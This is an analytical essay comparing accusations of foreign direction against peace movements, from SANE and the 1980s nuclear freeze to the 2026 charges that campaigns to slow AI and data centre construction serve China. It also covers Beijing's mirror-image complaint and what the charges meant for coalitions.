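SANE had a good case for excluding Communists. A test ban treaty would need the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, so SANE could not risk letting a group of hostile senators define the organisation. Appearances aside, people bound by party discipline could stop an organisation from responding to a Soviet act, as the Japanese Communists did over the tests of 1961. The World Peace Council's record had already given Cousins reason to expect such obstruction.

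Later events seem to support Cousins's judgement. In 1962 and 1963 he carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev during the test ban negotiations, which he probably could not have done if newspapers had spent three years calling his organisation a communist front. In May 1963 Dodd co-sponsored a Senate resolution in favour of a ban on atmospheric and underwater tests. But the treaty had many causes, including the missile crisis and public fear of fallout, and Dodd could have changed his mind about testing while keeping the same view of SANE.

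The first objection to the board's decision is that it punished groups whose members had no connection with communism. The board withdrew the charters of all the New York groups and asked them to prove themselves. Because it acted under pressure from a senator who could summon witnesses, the decision looked like an admission that his accusation was broadly right. Members who had joined partly because they disliked political intimidation now saw their own leaders cooperating with it.

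Exclusion is also hard to enforce. Communists in 1960 had good reason to hide their membership, so a national office could only question people, rely on informers or trust what members told it. David Riesman, a Harvard sociologist who defended SANE, told The Harvard Crimson that its management was completely free of communists but acknowledged how hard it was to keep them out.

The purge did not end the accusations. In 1961, months after SANE had reorganised in New York, senators led by James Eastland of Mississippi brought up communist infiltration again. SANE's political director, Sanford Gottlieb, replied that it had already dealt with the problem. H. Stuart Hughes, a historian and national sponsor of SANE, thought the senators wanted to discredit the whole disarmament movement by linking it to communism. If Hughes was right, no purge could have satisfied them, though this one did give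 Gottlieb something concrete to point to.

The decision is difficult to judge because reliable figures for the members and chapters SANE lost are hard to find. A few dozen activists would have been a small loss compared with the value of access to the White House, but losing most of the organisers in America's largest city would have been far more serious. Some prominent supporters clearly stayed, since Hughes and Riesman were both still defending SANE after the reorganisation.

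### The freeze

Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, drafted the "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" in 1980. It asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, in a way that each could verify. Three religious and pacifist organisations joined her institute in publishing it that April. The demand applied equally to both countries and was simple enough for a voter to understand on a ballot paper.

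At first the freeze campaign appealed mainly to pacifists and environmentalists. It spread during 1981 as Reagan increased arms spending, spoke harshly about the Soviet Union and remarked that a limited nuclear war was possible, according to *The SDI a further challenge for the US anti nuclear movement*. On 5 August 1982 the House of Representatives considered a resolution for an immediate negotiated freeze, but voted instead, by a margin of two, for a freeze only after both countries had cut their forces to equal levels. This was close to what Reagan wanted (Congressional Research Service, 1982).

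On 4 October, a month before the elections, Reagan told veterans in Ohio that "some who want the weakening of America" had inspired the movement and were manipulating honest people (broadcast in the MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Freeze Issue* (1982)). He did not say who these people were. The same day, while campaigning for the young candidate John Kasich, he said that demonstrators were sincere but "they've been manipulated by some people who know what they're doing" (Reagan Library (1982)).

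Voters in eight states and the District of Columbia backed freeze measures that November, with nearly 11 million votes in favour. Nine days after the election, a reporter asked Reagan whether he had evidence of foreign involvement. He said there was plenty, and that "foreign agents" had been sent to help "instigate" and "create" the movement. Earlier he had accused only unnamed people who wanted a weaker America.

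### A reading list from the White House

The next day, reporters asked Reagan's spokesman, Larry Speakes, for the evidence. He read out a list of State Department reports, an earlier House report on Soviet forgeries and several magazine articles, two of them from Reader's Digest. The Reagan Library's *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze 11/01/1982-12/31/1982* (1982) contains the transcript and a summary of that evening's television news. The television reporter had checked several of the official documents and found no mention of the American freeze movement. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan said that he had as much access to intelligence as the president and that no agency had ever made "the least suggestion" that the Soviets were behind the movement.

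John Barron made the most specific accusation in a magazine article, *The KGB's Magical War for 'Peace'*. He wrote that "nuclear freeze" was the name of the KGB's campaign to secure Soviet military superiority. He argued that the KGB had helped to organise and launch the American campaign at a meeting of some 300 activists in Washington in March 1981. His evidence was that two Soviet visitors took part and that one of them, the embassy counsellor Yuri Kapralov, was a KGB officer. He cited three intelligence or security services, which he refused to name.

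Kapralov may well have worked for the KGB, but the organisers said they had invited the Soviet speakers for information and that everyone knew who they were. The dates also weaken Barron's charge. Forsberg's call had been circulating for almost a year by the time of the meeting, and it came out ten months before the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev proposed his own freeze.

The campaign's spokesman, Reuben McCornack, called the accusation a red herring and said the World Peace Council had no role in the campaign. The Christian Science Monitor's *Reagan's remarks and a rebuttal* printed Forsberg's answer alongside the president's words. Mark Hatfield, a Republican senator who had sponsored a freeze resolution, said he would demand the names of the agents, and Morton Halperin of the American Civil Liberties Union accused Reagan of McCarthyism.

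SANE had no such ally in 1960, or at least did not use one. By 1982 a politician who alleged communist influence risked comparison with Joseph McCarthy, the senator notorious for his unsupported accusations, so denying the charge was much safer than it would have been twenty years earlier.

### What the House committee and the FBI concluded

The House Intelligence Committee heard evidence on Soviet influence operations in closed session in July 1982 and released an edited record in December. Its chairman, Edward Boland, said in a press release that the hearings provided "no evidence that the Soviets direct, manage or manipulate the nuclear freeze movement". This was his own summary, not a formal finding by the committee. The release survives in a Wall Street Journal editorial that attacked him for it. A White House official kept the editorial in a file now held by the Reagan Library, *Soviet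 "Active Measures" and the Freeze 1983* (1983).

Both sides could quote the main witness, Edward O'Malley of the FBI. He testified that KGB officers had told their contacts to attend meetings, help plan demonstrations and report on coalitions in the peace movement. He also described "significant involvement" by communist organisations in a rally in New York on 12 June 1982, but did not credit them with its turnout of some 500,000. According to Time's *The KGB*, he said that the KGB had not manipulated the American movement "significantly".

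The Wall Street Journal replied that nobody had ever claimed communists were responsible for the crowd. It said the freeze movement should expel its communists anyway, as American unions had once done. The newspaper was right that communist involvement could matter without control. But Barron had claimed that the KGB helped to launch the campaign, and Reagan had said in November that foreign agents helped to create it. Kenneth deGraffenreid, an official on the National Security Council, also softened the charge in a memo of 4 January 1983. He wrote that the hearings supported the president's "careful and limited statement that there is influence", although Reagan had claimed more than influence.

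The FBI's own report followed in March. Bill Young, a Republican congressman from Florida, asked for parts of a much longer secret version and had them printed in the Congressional Record. In his introductory speech, he presented them as proof that Soviet influence operations were succeeding. The FBI concluded that the Soviets neither dominated the peace and freeze movements nor directly controlled or manipulated them. It added that a Soviet campaign didn't need control to be effective.

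The report is most useful on the New York rally, which a separate body, the June 12 Committee, organised with over 100 national sponsors. The sponsors included the American Communist Party, which the FBI said took Soviet instructions and money, and the US Peace Council, an affiliate of the World Peace Council under Communist leadership. The US Peace Council had at least one seat on the executive committee, and one of its officials handled the logistics. Its representatives argued that the rally should criticise only American weapons. After some internal trouble, the committee compromised on a call that addressed every nuclear government but had a "primary focus" on the United States.

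Some of this influence was therefore real and affected the wording. But the compromise is weaker evidence of Soviet success than Young thought. The committee explained that Moscow already supported a bilateral freeze, while Washington did not, and the marchers were mostly Americans trying to change their own government. Independent pacifists might have chosen the same focus even if no communists had been involved.

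The call also claimed that the United States had more nuclear bombs than all other countries combined, which a more sceptical committee might have questioned. Later estimates put the Soviet stockpile well above the American one by 1982, though the Soviet figures were secret at the time.

Another government document gives a reason to doubt that Moscow had created the freeze campaign. On 23 November 1982, a unit that monitored foreign broadcasts for the US government reviewed Soviet statements and found that the campaign's strength seemed to have surprised Soviet commentators that spring. Soviet leaders praised the movement in general terms but did not endorse any of its specific proposals. The memo describes a government amplifying a movement it found useful rather than directing it. It is in the same Reagan Library folder as the evidence that officials were collecting for the president.

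None of this could show who would benefit from a freeze. Reagan argued that the Soviet Union was ahead in nuclear weapons and that a freeze would preserve its lead. According to one television report, experts generally thought the two sides were roughly equal.

### Support after the accusation

There is no sign that Reagan's charge caused supporters to abandon the freeze campaign. The campaign won most of the November ballots, which came a month after he first made the charge. A critic at the Heritage Foundation conceded in *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982) that the idea had "struck a responsive chord" with a sizeable part of the electorate. In May 1983, two months after the FBI's report, the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149, though with amendments that weakened it. A small loss of support could not be detected without polls from just before and after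 the speech.

The freeze campaign declined later, which *Nuclear Freeze campaign* attributes to a rapid fall in media attention after 1983, Reagan's own arms talks, and his landslide victory in 1984 over a candidate who supported the freeze. In 1987 the campaign merged with SANE, which had expelled its communists in 1960.

### Whether there is a rule in this

These three cases don't show whether accused campaigns should deny the charge and ask for evidence, because each campaign was guilty to a different degree, and the effect of the reply can't be separated from the effect of the facts. The freeze campaign denied the charge, asked for evidence and kept its support, but it also had the least to hide. The World Peace Council could have issued the same denial, but any defector with documents could have disproved it.

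The periods also differ, since keeping communist members was considerably riskier for an American peace group in 1960 than in 1982. The measures of success are not comparable either, because the Council counted signatures, SANE wanted a treaty and the freeze campaign won referendums. All three were large enough to leave records. Small groups that collapsed after an accusation may have been more typical, but they would be much harder to find.

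SANE's case is the least affected by these problems, but it supports only a modest conclusion. Senators accused SANE both before and after its purge, so excluding people can't be relied on to satisfy accusers. Exclusion may still be worthwhile if the people excluded are preventing the organisation from speaking freely. Cousins's standard of equal criticism seems better suited to that purpose than a ban on party members. The June 12 Committee could have applied that standard by asking the US Peace Council to sign one sentence against Soviet missiles.

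None of the three campaigns seems to have answered the accusation by publishing a complete list of its donors, committee members and contacts with officials, so full disclosure went untested. The freeze campaign came closest with its meeting in Washington, which was open enough that the organisers could say everybody knew the Soviet speakers were Soviets. That was a good answer to a charge of secret direction, but Barron still treated the speakers' presence as proof.

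Before it responds, a campaign accused of foreign control can check who funds its partners and who sits on the committees of its joint events. Joint events matter because opponents can use them against a campaign that did not run them, as Reagan did when he cited the New York rally. A coalition accused of helping China in 2026 would face the same difficulty if it shared a platform with an organisation it had not checked. If it denied the charge outright and was wrong about even one committee member, the true parts of its denial would be harder to believe.

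## The charge that slowing AI serves China, and its Chinese counterpart

In 2026 American politicians, investors and think tanks accused opponents of the AI boom of helping China, while Chinese state media accused Americans who want a slowdown of trying to hold China back. Most of the American accusers meant local campaigns against data centres over issues like electricity bills and water. But Senator Bernie Sanders campaigns against both new data centres and superintelligence, and his critics often treated the two causes as one movement.

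| Accuser | 2026 | Accusation | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Bessent, Treasury Secretary | April | Sanders invited foreigners to tell the United States how to regulate AI | Foreign advice; nothing about control or money |
| Bitcoin Policy Institute | May | Chinese state media, a donor in Shanghai and European billionaires support the campaign against data centres | Funding and amplification, with hints of direction |
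| Doug Burgum, Interior Secretary | May | Foreign "dark money" pays for some local opposition | Funding |
| Kevin O'Leary, data centre investor | By June | Two groups in Utah work for the Chinese government | Direction |
| X, the social media company | August | Fake Chinese accounts post about American AI and energy | Amplification |
| David Sacks, adviser to Trump | September | The American campaign is manufactured, and China would race ahead during a pause | Direction by persons unnamed; benefit |
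| Donald Trump | September | A "sick conspiracy" against AI pleases only China | Benefit |

### Two Chinese professors on a Senate panel

On the evening of 29 April, Sanders hosted a 75-minute discussion at the Capitol on the threat from AI. The speakers included Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal. Two Chinese experts, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, joined online. Xue, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance and is a counsellor of the State Council, the country's cabinet. Zeng is dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

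All four thought warnings of human extinction from people such as the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton were not overstated, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). Zeng said existing systems pose catastrophic risks because people overestimate what the systems understand. Xue described international governance as fragmented and called the US–China race an "inaccurate narrative". He said the two countries share an interest in safety research and in giving the rest of the world access to the technology.

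The objections began before anyone spoke. Bessent wrote on X that Sanders was "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", and compared this to asking Hugo Chávez for economic advice (quoted in Domino Theory). Michael Sobolik, a China specialist at the Hudson Institute, told Fox News that he respected Sanders's concerns but that Americans shouldn't discuss them in partnership with the Chinese Communist Party. Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman, pointed out that Beijing had just blocked Meta from buying the AI start-up Manus. He thought it absurd to give China a say in American policy while it was keeping American companies out.

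Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi, "leading scientists in America can sit down with leading scientists in China", according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). His reply is a good answer to people who object to any contact. None of the critics offered evidence that the Chinese government had arranged the event, and both men's posts were public knowledge.

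The panel was still easy to attack. Tegmark criticised American regulation as uniquely lax, but Broadband Breakfast's account contains no criticism of Chinese developers or the Chinese government. To meet SANE's old test of whether a person can criticise other countries by the same standard, someone would at least have had to ask about something Beijing had done. A month earlier, Sanders had also introduced a bill with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to stop the construction of AI data centres in the United States until Congress passes wider rules. Critics could therefore describe the panel as Chinese officials advising a senator whose bill would bind only Americans.

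### Money from Shanghai and Switzerland

The most detailed accusation is *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI*, published on 18 May 2026 by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, which promotes Bitcoin and American computing infrastructure. The report's author, Sam Lyman, had been Bessent's chief speechwriter and before that worked for Riot Platforms, a cryptocurrency and AI infrastructure company. His report and Bessent's objection are therefore less independent of each other than they look, though his connections don't make him wrong.

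Lyman's strongest evidence concerns Neville Roy Singham, an American living in Shanghai who has given about $278 million to six American non-profits. The New York Times reported in 2023 that Singham's network spread Chinese government positions and had supplied roughly a quarter of the budget of CodePink, an anti-war group. In January 2026 CodePink attacked two of Meta's data centres and presented the fight as resistance to "the new Cold War on China". This is decent evidence that a donor sympathetic to Beijing helps fund one opponent of data centres.

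Lyman doesn't establish that the money comes from the Chinese government. One of the non-profits says that Singham sold his company and gave away most of his wealth, which would explain the donations without Chinese government money. To link the money to China, Lyman relies on a charge sheet in which Delhi police called the Chinese government the network's "ultimate paymaster". In his conclusion, he describes this allegation as "judicially identified", but a charge sheet contains accusations that a court has yet to test. He also notes that American prosecutors have charged nobody in the network under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political work for a foreign government to register.

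Most of the other money in the report is European. Lyman writes that six foreign-linked charities, including those of the Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss and the British billionaire Alan Parker, have given over $2 billion to American advocacy groups, a figure that covers all kinds of causes. He also cites a separate count, which found that 12 groups opposing data centres had received $39 million from foreign donors, though those groups do other work too. He links Parker's Oak Foundation to China through grants to environmental groups that wanted to reduce emissions from China's overseas construction programme. Swiss money is not evidence of Chinese control, though a coalition might reasonably want to disclose it.

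Lyman also argues from timing. In December 2025 more than 230 organisations demanded a national moratorium on new data centres in a letter organised by the environmental group Food & Water Watch. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduced their bill 107 days later. Lyman thinks this speed suggests a coordinated operation, but three and a half months is an ordinary time for a sympathetic senator to respond to a coalition letter. Some of his other dates contradict each other. He puts Xue's interview with the Chinese broadcaster CGTN in February 2025, then says it came less than three months before the Sanders panel, which was 14 months later. He also attributes the word "counterproductive", about American chip controls, to Xue, though he had earlier identified it as the broadcaster's own summary.

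The report concedes that Americans have legitimate concerns about water and electricity, and that investigators would have to establish "whether the streams formally coordinate". It doesn't mention PauseAI, ControlAI or the Future of Life Institute. Lyman's evidence is therefore mostly irrelevant to the organisations campaigning for a treaty, unless they form a coalition with the groups he names. An organiser who invited CodePink would soon have to answer reporters' questions about Singham's money.

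Other people made stronger accusations on less evidence. O'Leary, who is backing a huge data centre in Utah, claimed that two local groups were working for the Chinese government. Both groups deny it, and WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm* found that evidence for a coordinated Chinese campaign "remains thin". Burgum told an audience in May that opposition was "not organic and local", in remarks quoted in Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026). The investor Gavin Baker was more tentative, saying on the podcast All-In that it was starting to seem as if there might be a campaign funded by the Chinese Communist Party.

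Letters to the Justice Department from Senator Cotton's office and Representative Gooden's office (2026) both draw on Lyman's report, so they add little evidence of their own. Cotton, like Lyman, accepted that people have valid concerns about energy costs.

The networks Lyman describes also seem too small to explain the scale of the opposition. *Anatomy of a Psy-op*, a later report from his Bitcoin Policy Institute, counted 21 data centre campaigns by the Party for Socialism and Liberation in 14 states. Another count found 142 activist groups in 24 states. One counts campaigns and the other counts groups, but even on the accusers' figures the party's campaigns look like a small part of the opposition. Jim Prosser, a communications consultant in Silicon Valley, said that if Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Kathy Hochul, the Democratic governor of New York, agree on something,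 it is "probably not a Chinese psyop" (Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026)).

### Two hundred accounts out of 200,000

Chinese attempts to amplify the opposition are better documented. State outlets have openly published on the subject, including a CGTN video that blamed data centres for rising American energy prices. Lyman contrasts this with China's subsidies, which cover up to half the energy costs of some of its own AI data centres, and writes that "the asymmetry is what gives the operation away". The contrast is good evidence of what Beijing wants, but not of who runs local residents' groups in the United States.

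Some efforts were covert. In June OpenAI reported that a network of fake American personas had used its products to make images and posts against data centres. It traced the operators to a private Chinese technology company that works for provincial governments. In late August X said it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, about 200 of which had posted about American AI and energy policy.

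Renée DiResta, who spent five years analysing such networks at the Stanford Internet Observatory, examined both cases in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*. She accepts that the accounts were real and that X was right to remove them, but she distinguishes the effort behind them from their impact. OpenAI found no evidence that the posts had spread much beyond the network. Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who reconstructed some of the activity on X, found that the accounts had essentially no audience. X hasn't disclosed how many people saw the 200 accounts' posts or what the other 199,800 were doing. DiResta also notes that both companies have a commercial interest in the subject.

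Graphika, a firm that maps online networks, similarly found that "domestic US actors are leading the online anti-data center conversation", according to *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers*. Some of those who doubt that China played a meaningful role like data centres. Masley, in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, describes himself as pro-market and attributes the backlash to a dislike of building and energy use that went unnoticed in the 2010s, when American energy demand was flat.

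A more successful operation could have gone undetected. But the known accounts were trying to join an argument that Americans had already started, and they appear to have failed.

### What Sacks and Trump said

Sacks was Trump's AI and cryptocurrency adviser until May and now co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers. According to *US, China Psy-Op Accusations Signal Deep Distrust on AI Regulation* (Siegel, 2026), he said in September that China has no comparable "doomer" groups, and treated their absence as a sign that the American campaign is manufactured. "Psy-op", short for psychological operation, was originally a military term for propaganda aimed at foreigners.

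The scarcity of Chinese groups campaigning for limits on AI is weak evidence that the American groups are controlled from abroad. The Chinese government restricts independent political organisations of every kind, so China would have few such groups whether or not the American ones were genuine. China also has no independent trade unions, and that is not taken as evidence of foreign control over American unions.

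Sacks has also changed whom he publicly blames for the campaign. In November 2025 he blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of American billionaires associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good and has long funded work on AI risk (Fortune (2025)). Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, made a similar case in a Stanford student newspaper. He linked two non-profits that helped organise the "Pacing the Frontier" letter to the movement through their leaders' careers and their donors. Shared donors don't prove Wang's claim that someone planned the events of the summer, but some of the connections are real, and a campaign should expect questions about them. They also make Chinese funding less necessary as an explanation, because a campaign paid for by rich Americans doesn't need money from Beijing.

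On 4 June Trump rejected the claim that China was behind the opposition to data centres, telling reporters that "they do things to us, and we do things to them" (Washington Examiner, *Trump denies China is funding data center opposition movement in US*, 2026). On 31 August, however, he wrote that China "could not be happier with this anti Data Center movement" (Washington Examiner, *Trump says communities that don't build data centers will be 'backwards'*). Two weeks later, after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump wrote that there was "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" and that only China was happy about it.

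In the full posts, published in Zee News' *Trump vs. Silicon Valley*, Trump criticises Amodei but names no conspirators. He explicitly claims only that China is pleased and benefits. His closing warning to "Treasonists" and "Traitors" implies something worse, but he offered no evidence that anyone in Beijing had directed or paid for anything.

### If only one country slows down

The claim that slowing AI benefits China deserves a more careful answer than the others. In June Sacks put the American lead over China at six to nine months and said that "every month counts" (Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). In July a Chinese model, Kimi K3, took first place on Frontend Code Arena, a coding leaderboard, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

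If Sacks's estimate is right and only American companies stop for a year, Chinese companies that keep up their pace would draw level after six to nine months and end the year three to six months ahead. Anyone who thinks the leading country will set the world's technical standards and have the stronger army would regard that as a disaster. It could also be bad for safety, since American campaigners have much less influence over a Chinese developer than over one in San Francisco.

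The calculation assumes that Chinese developers would do equally well without new American models to learn from. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *America's AI doomers are doing Beijing's work* cites a White House accusation that China steals American AI on an "industrial scale". If Chinese progress depends heavily on copying, an American halt would slow China too, though probably not by as much. The size of the lead is also in dispute. Trump wrote in September that the United States was ahead "by a lot". If so, a short pause would do less damage than Sacks suggests.

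A ban on new data centres would work more slowly than a halt in training, because companies could keep using the ones they have. But the damage to the American position might last longer. The same opinion piece says that Chinese projects can go from planning to operation in months while American ones take years. Democratic senator Mark Warner called the Sanders bill "idiocy" that would give China the edge, and his fellow Democrat John Fetterman called it "China First".

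Campaigners usually reply that they want both the US and China to stop. Sanders ended his panel by saying he wanted to "bring countries together", as they had come together over nuclear weapons. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues and the September moratorium statement would also cover both countries. Sacks's warning in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* about what happens "if we just pause all development" is therefore not an argument against these proposals.

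The reply doesn't fit everything Sanders has asked for. His data centre bill covers only the United States. In August he also wrote to three leading AI companies and told them to pause or Congress would make them, according to *Senator Sanders Warns Tech Giants* (Bannister, 2026), published on a conservative site. Congress can't make a Chinese company pause, so Mittal reasonably argues in *Bernie Sanders's AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams* that this sort of pause would benefit China, whatever Sanders hopes will happen afterwards.

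Even a campaign that asks only for a mutual halt might win a halt in just one country, because its supporters vote in only one of the two. Sacks wrote on X that China was "very unlikely to join a global agreement" (Asianet Newsable's *AI Debate*), and Beijing has so far agreed to talk without accepting any limit on its developers. A campaign could ask for American restrictions to take effect only when China accepts the same ones and inspectors can check them. That would answer the charge that slowing AI serves China, but it lets each government wait for the other. Some campaigners think the danger is too close to wait and would accept a one-sided pause. They can defend that position, but only by admitting that it may help China and arguing that the risk is worth taking.

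Some demands are hardly open to this charge. A rule that makes companies liable for harm to children, for example, would do little to weaken the United States' position in any race. At the panel, Tegmark described meeting Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, and said it made no sense to permit such products "because China".

### Paid messages about the Chinese threat

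Supporters of rapid development also use undisclosed money. In May the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that Build American AI, a non-profit linked to a political fund backed by technology investors and executives, was paying social media influencers. The influencers first praised American AI in posts about family life and personal productivity, then warned about China in a second phase. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* says the organisers suggested scripts, some posts didn't make clear who had paid for them, and several creators turned the work down because they disliked the focus on China.

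People's Daily Online's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026) puts the fee at about $5,000 for a TikTok video and quotes one of the scripts, in which a parent worries that China will get her children's data and take American jobs, then says "I'm Team USA!" The political fund's donors include Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, whose co-founder Marc Andreessen had criticised Sanders's panel.

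By the standards used above, this is documented funding, and a supplied script is closer to direction than anything Lyman found in the data centre groups. The donors would also benefit, because fear of China is one of the main arguments against regulating them. But they are American companies and investors, who may legally campaign for their own interests, while the accusations against the other side concern a foreign government. The payment also doesn't show that people who worry about China are insincere, since Warner and Sobolik seem to hold much the same view without being given a script.

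People's Daily, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, published its article on the same day as OpenAI's report on the covert Chinese accounts. The article argued that the influencers, American intelligence assessments, congressional hearings and government tests of Chinese models all belong to one effort to exaggerate the Chinese threat. Its evidence is that their messages are similar. Lyman makes the same weak argument when he treats "convergence on a single policy outcome" as a finding.

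### The accusation from Beijing

Siegel describes two Chinese complaints. The state-owned Global Times responded to Amodei's September essay by accusing the American "tech right" of waging a "silent AI Cold War". Its real purpose, according to the article, was "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Two weeks earlier, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV had made a more measured argument. It said that nobody would take American efforts to control dangerous AI abroad seriously while the US government had not subjected its own companies to real scrutiny.

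On 14 September a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson also warned against "fear-mongering". Siegel says the spokesperson was answering a question about Amodei's concerns, while Zee News says the question was whether Chinese AI threatened American security. The spokesperson was dismissing the case for a slowdown only if Siegel's version is correct.

The Global Times accusation is about hidden motives, and neither Siegel nor Zee News reports any document or witness that supports it. But it rests on a plausible claim that the United States would benefit. If both countries stopped today, the United States would keep its lead for as long as the halt lasted, just as Reagan argued that a nuclear freeze would preserve a Soviet lead. A Chinese reader also has reason to be suspicious because Amodei has publicly supported restrictions on chip exports to China for years, and the American government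 tightened them again in November.

So the promise of a mutual halt is the best answer to American critics, but Chinese critics can object to it. To satisfy both, a treaty might let the country that is behind catch up to an agreed level, or share the benefits of existing systems. It would be difficult to persuade Warner to accept either, and harder still to persuade Trump.

The complaint on the CCTV-linked account is easier to answer because American campaigners largely agree with it. They too want American companies to face independent testing and legal liability. Progress toward these requirements at home would make an American proposal to Beijing more credible, although critics like Sacks would say it slowed the United States first.

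Attacks from both capitals count against the idea that Beijing directs the AI safety movement, since a government would not normally have its newspapers denounce its own operation. Campaigners may also want to cite the attacks as proof that they serve neither side, but the Chinese government could dislike a slowdown that binds China and still welcome local opposition to American data centres. Its state media's behaviour fits that combination quite well. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, whom Siegel quotes, thinks each country sees the variety of opinion at home and imagines a single adversarial plan on the other side.

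### What the charges did to the coalitions

No organisation seems to have publicly left a coalition for limits on AI, refused to sign a text or demanded new conditions because of China. But the evidence is thin, because journalists who covered the accusations mostly asked whether China was behind the opposition, and a union or church that quietly declined an invitation would not have made the news.

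Among people already opposed to data centres, the accusations may have backfired. *'Gaslighting 101'*, in the left-wing Raw Story, reports that talk of a foreign plot emboldened them, including a three-time Trump voter. Trump's post in August drew "rare frustration and confusion" from his followers, according to Axios' *Let data reign* (2026). O'Leary's claims worried some people in technology and conservative policy circles, who thought the claims would make AI harder to sell to the public (Reader Supported News' *Amid Data Center Protests, a Billionaire and the Trump Administration*). This evidence is anecdotal. People who have fought a data centre in their own town know first-hand that nobody in Beijing recruited them. Supporters of a superintelligence treaty have no such experience to rely on, so the charge might work better on them.

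The members disagree about China enough to cause trouble later. *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground* (Barrett, 2026) reports that both men think Washington is moving too slowly on AI. But Sanders wants American and Chinese scientists and governments to cooperate, while Bannon has spent years calling the Chinese Communist Party an enemy. A movement built on Bannon's view will find it hard to welcome a treaty that Xi has signed. CodePink is even further from Bannon than Sanders is, since it sees American hostility to China as part of the problem.

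Unions may be able to avoid the question of China for some time. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute's policies begin with bargaining rights, which Congress could strengthen without China's agreement. Union members in construction and manufacturing could still become concerned if opponents tell them that a moratorium would send the work to China.

Chip exports seem the most likely cause of an open dispute. A coalition can leave the issue out of a thirty-word statement but not out of a treaty. Scher and colleagues' draft depends on tracking AI chips in both countries, so negotiators would have to settle whether American restrictions on sales to China stay in force. Conservatives who fear China would probably insist on keeping the restrictions, while the Tricontinental Institute, a think tank funded by Singham, has opposed American chip controls since 2021.

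Eleven Labour MPs left Stop the War's list in 2022 when their party threatened them with a specific penalty. American coalition members don't seem to have faced a similar threat over China, but that could change. Congressional committees have demanded documents from three non-profits in Singham's network and asked the tax authorities to examine the network. If the Justice Department brought a case against any of these non-profits, its partners would have to decide within days whether to remain publicly listed alongside it.

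### From mockery to negotiation

Official talks have considerably weakened the objection that meeting with Chinese experts is disloyal. In April Bessent ridiculed Sanders for hearing Chinese views on AI regulation, but by the autumn he was leading the American side of an official dialogue with China on the subject. Lyman's report had wanted to filter out foreign influence until a time for negotiations, which it allowed might come, and negotiations began four months later. Campaigners accused of disloyalty can now point to the administration's own conduct.

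This helps campaigners less than it may appear to. A Treasury Secretary negotiates for his government, with intelligence briefings and the power to refuse. A campaigner who meets a Chinese counsellor has none of these, and Sobolik objected to partnerships of that kind. The talks also don't answer the claim that a one-sided slowdown would help China. Trump announced the dialogue less than two weeks after his post about the conspiracy, without withdrawing any of that post.

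## Bringing in people from rival powers

A treaty on AI needs China's agreement, so a coalition campaigning for a treaty will eventually want supporters there. It could work with people the Chinese government approves of, like the two professors who joined Sanders's panel, or look for independent critics, whom the government may treat as dissidents. It could also try to work with both groups, or work with neither and leave China to the diplomats.

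A coalition doesn't entirely control who joins it from a rival power. Where a state restricts independent organisations and decides who may travel, an open invitation will mostly bring people the state is content to let speak. They may be sincere, and some probably disagree with their government in private. Western peace campaigners spent much of the 1980s arguing about how to deal with this.

### An appeal addressed to both blocs

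In December 1979 NATO decided to deploy American cruise and Pershing II missiles in Western Europe, which Soviet SS-20 missiles could already reach. The following April, British campaigners including the historian E. P. Thompson and Ken Coates of the Bertrand Russell Peace Foundation launched an appeal for European Nuclear Disarmament. The text, available in the foundation's *European Nuclear Disarmament*, says of the two blocs that "guilt lies squarely upon both parties". The campaigners asked the Soviet Union to stop producing SS-20s and the United States not to go ahead with its new missiles. They also promised to defend the right of citizens in East and West to take part, and urged them to be loyal "not to 'East' or 'West', but to each other".

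The appeal's demands were less symmetric than its language. It called for a Europe free of nuclear weapons "from Poland to Portugal", but the SS-20s stood on Soviet territory, east of Poland, so such a zone would have removed the American missiles and left the SS-20s in place.

European Nuclear Disarmament (END) was the name of both a small British group and a series of annual conventions organised by an international Liaison Committee. The fullest history of both is *European Nuclear Disarmament* (2004) by Burke, who was active in the British group.

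### The Soviet Peace Committee's attack

Each communist government had an official peace committee to rally the population behind the state's foreign policy and encourage Western movements to campaign for the same things. In December 1982 the president of the Soviet committee, Yuri Zhukov, sent Western peace groups an open letter attacking END. He complained that END blamed both blocs equally and said it was splitting the anti-war movement in the interests of the United States and NATO.

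Zhukov also had a grievance about status. The Soviet committee had expected a leading role at the next convention, in West Berlin in May 1983, but the Liaison Committee had decided that only people who had signed the appeal could participate fully. Anyone else from the East could come as an observer.

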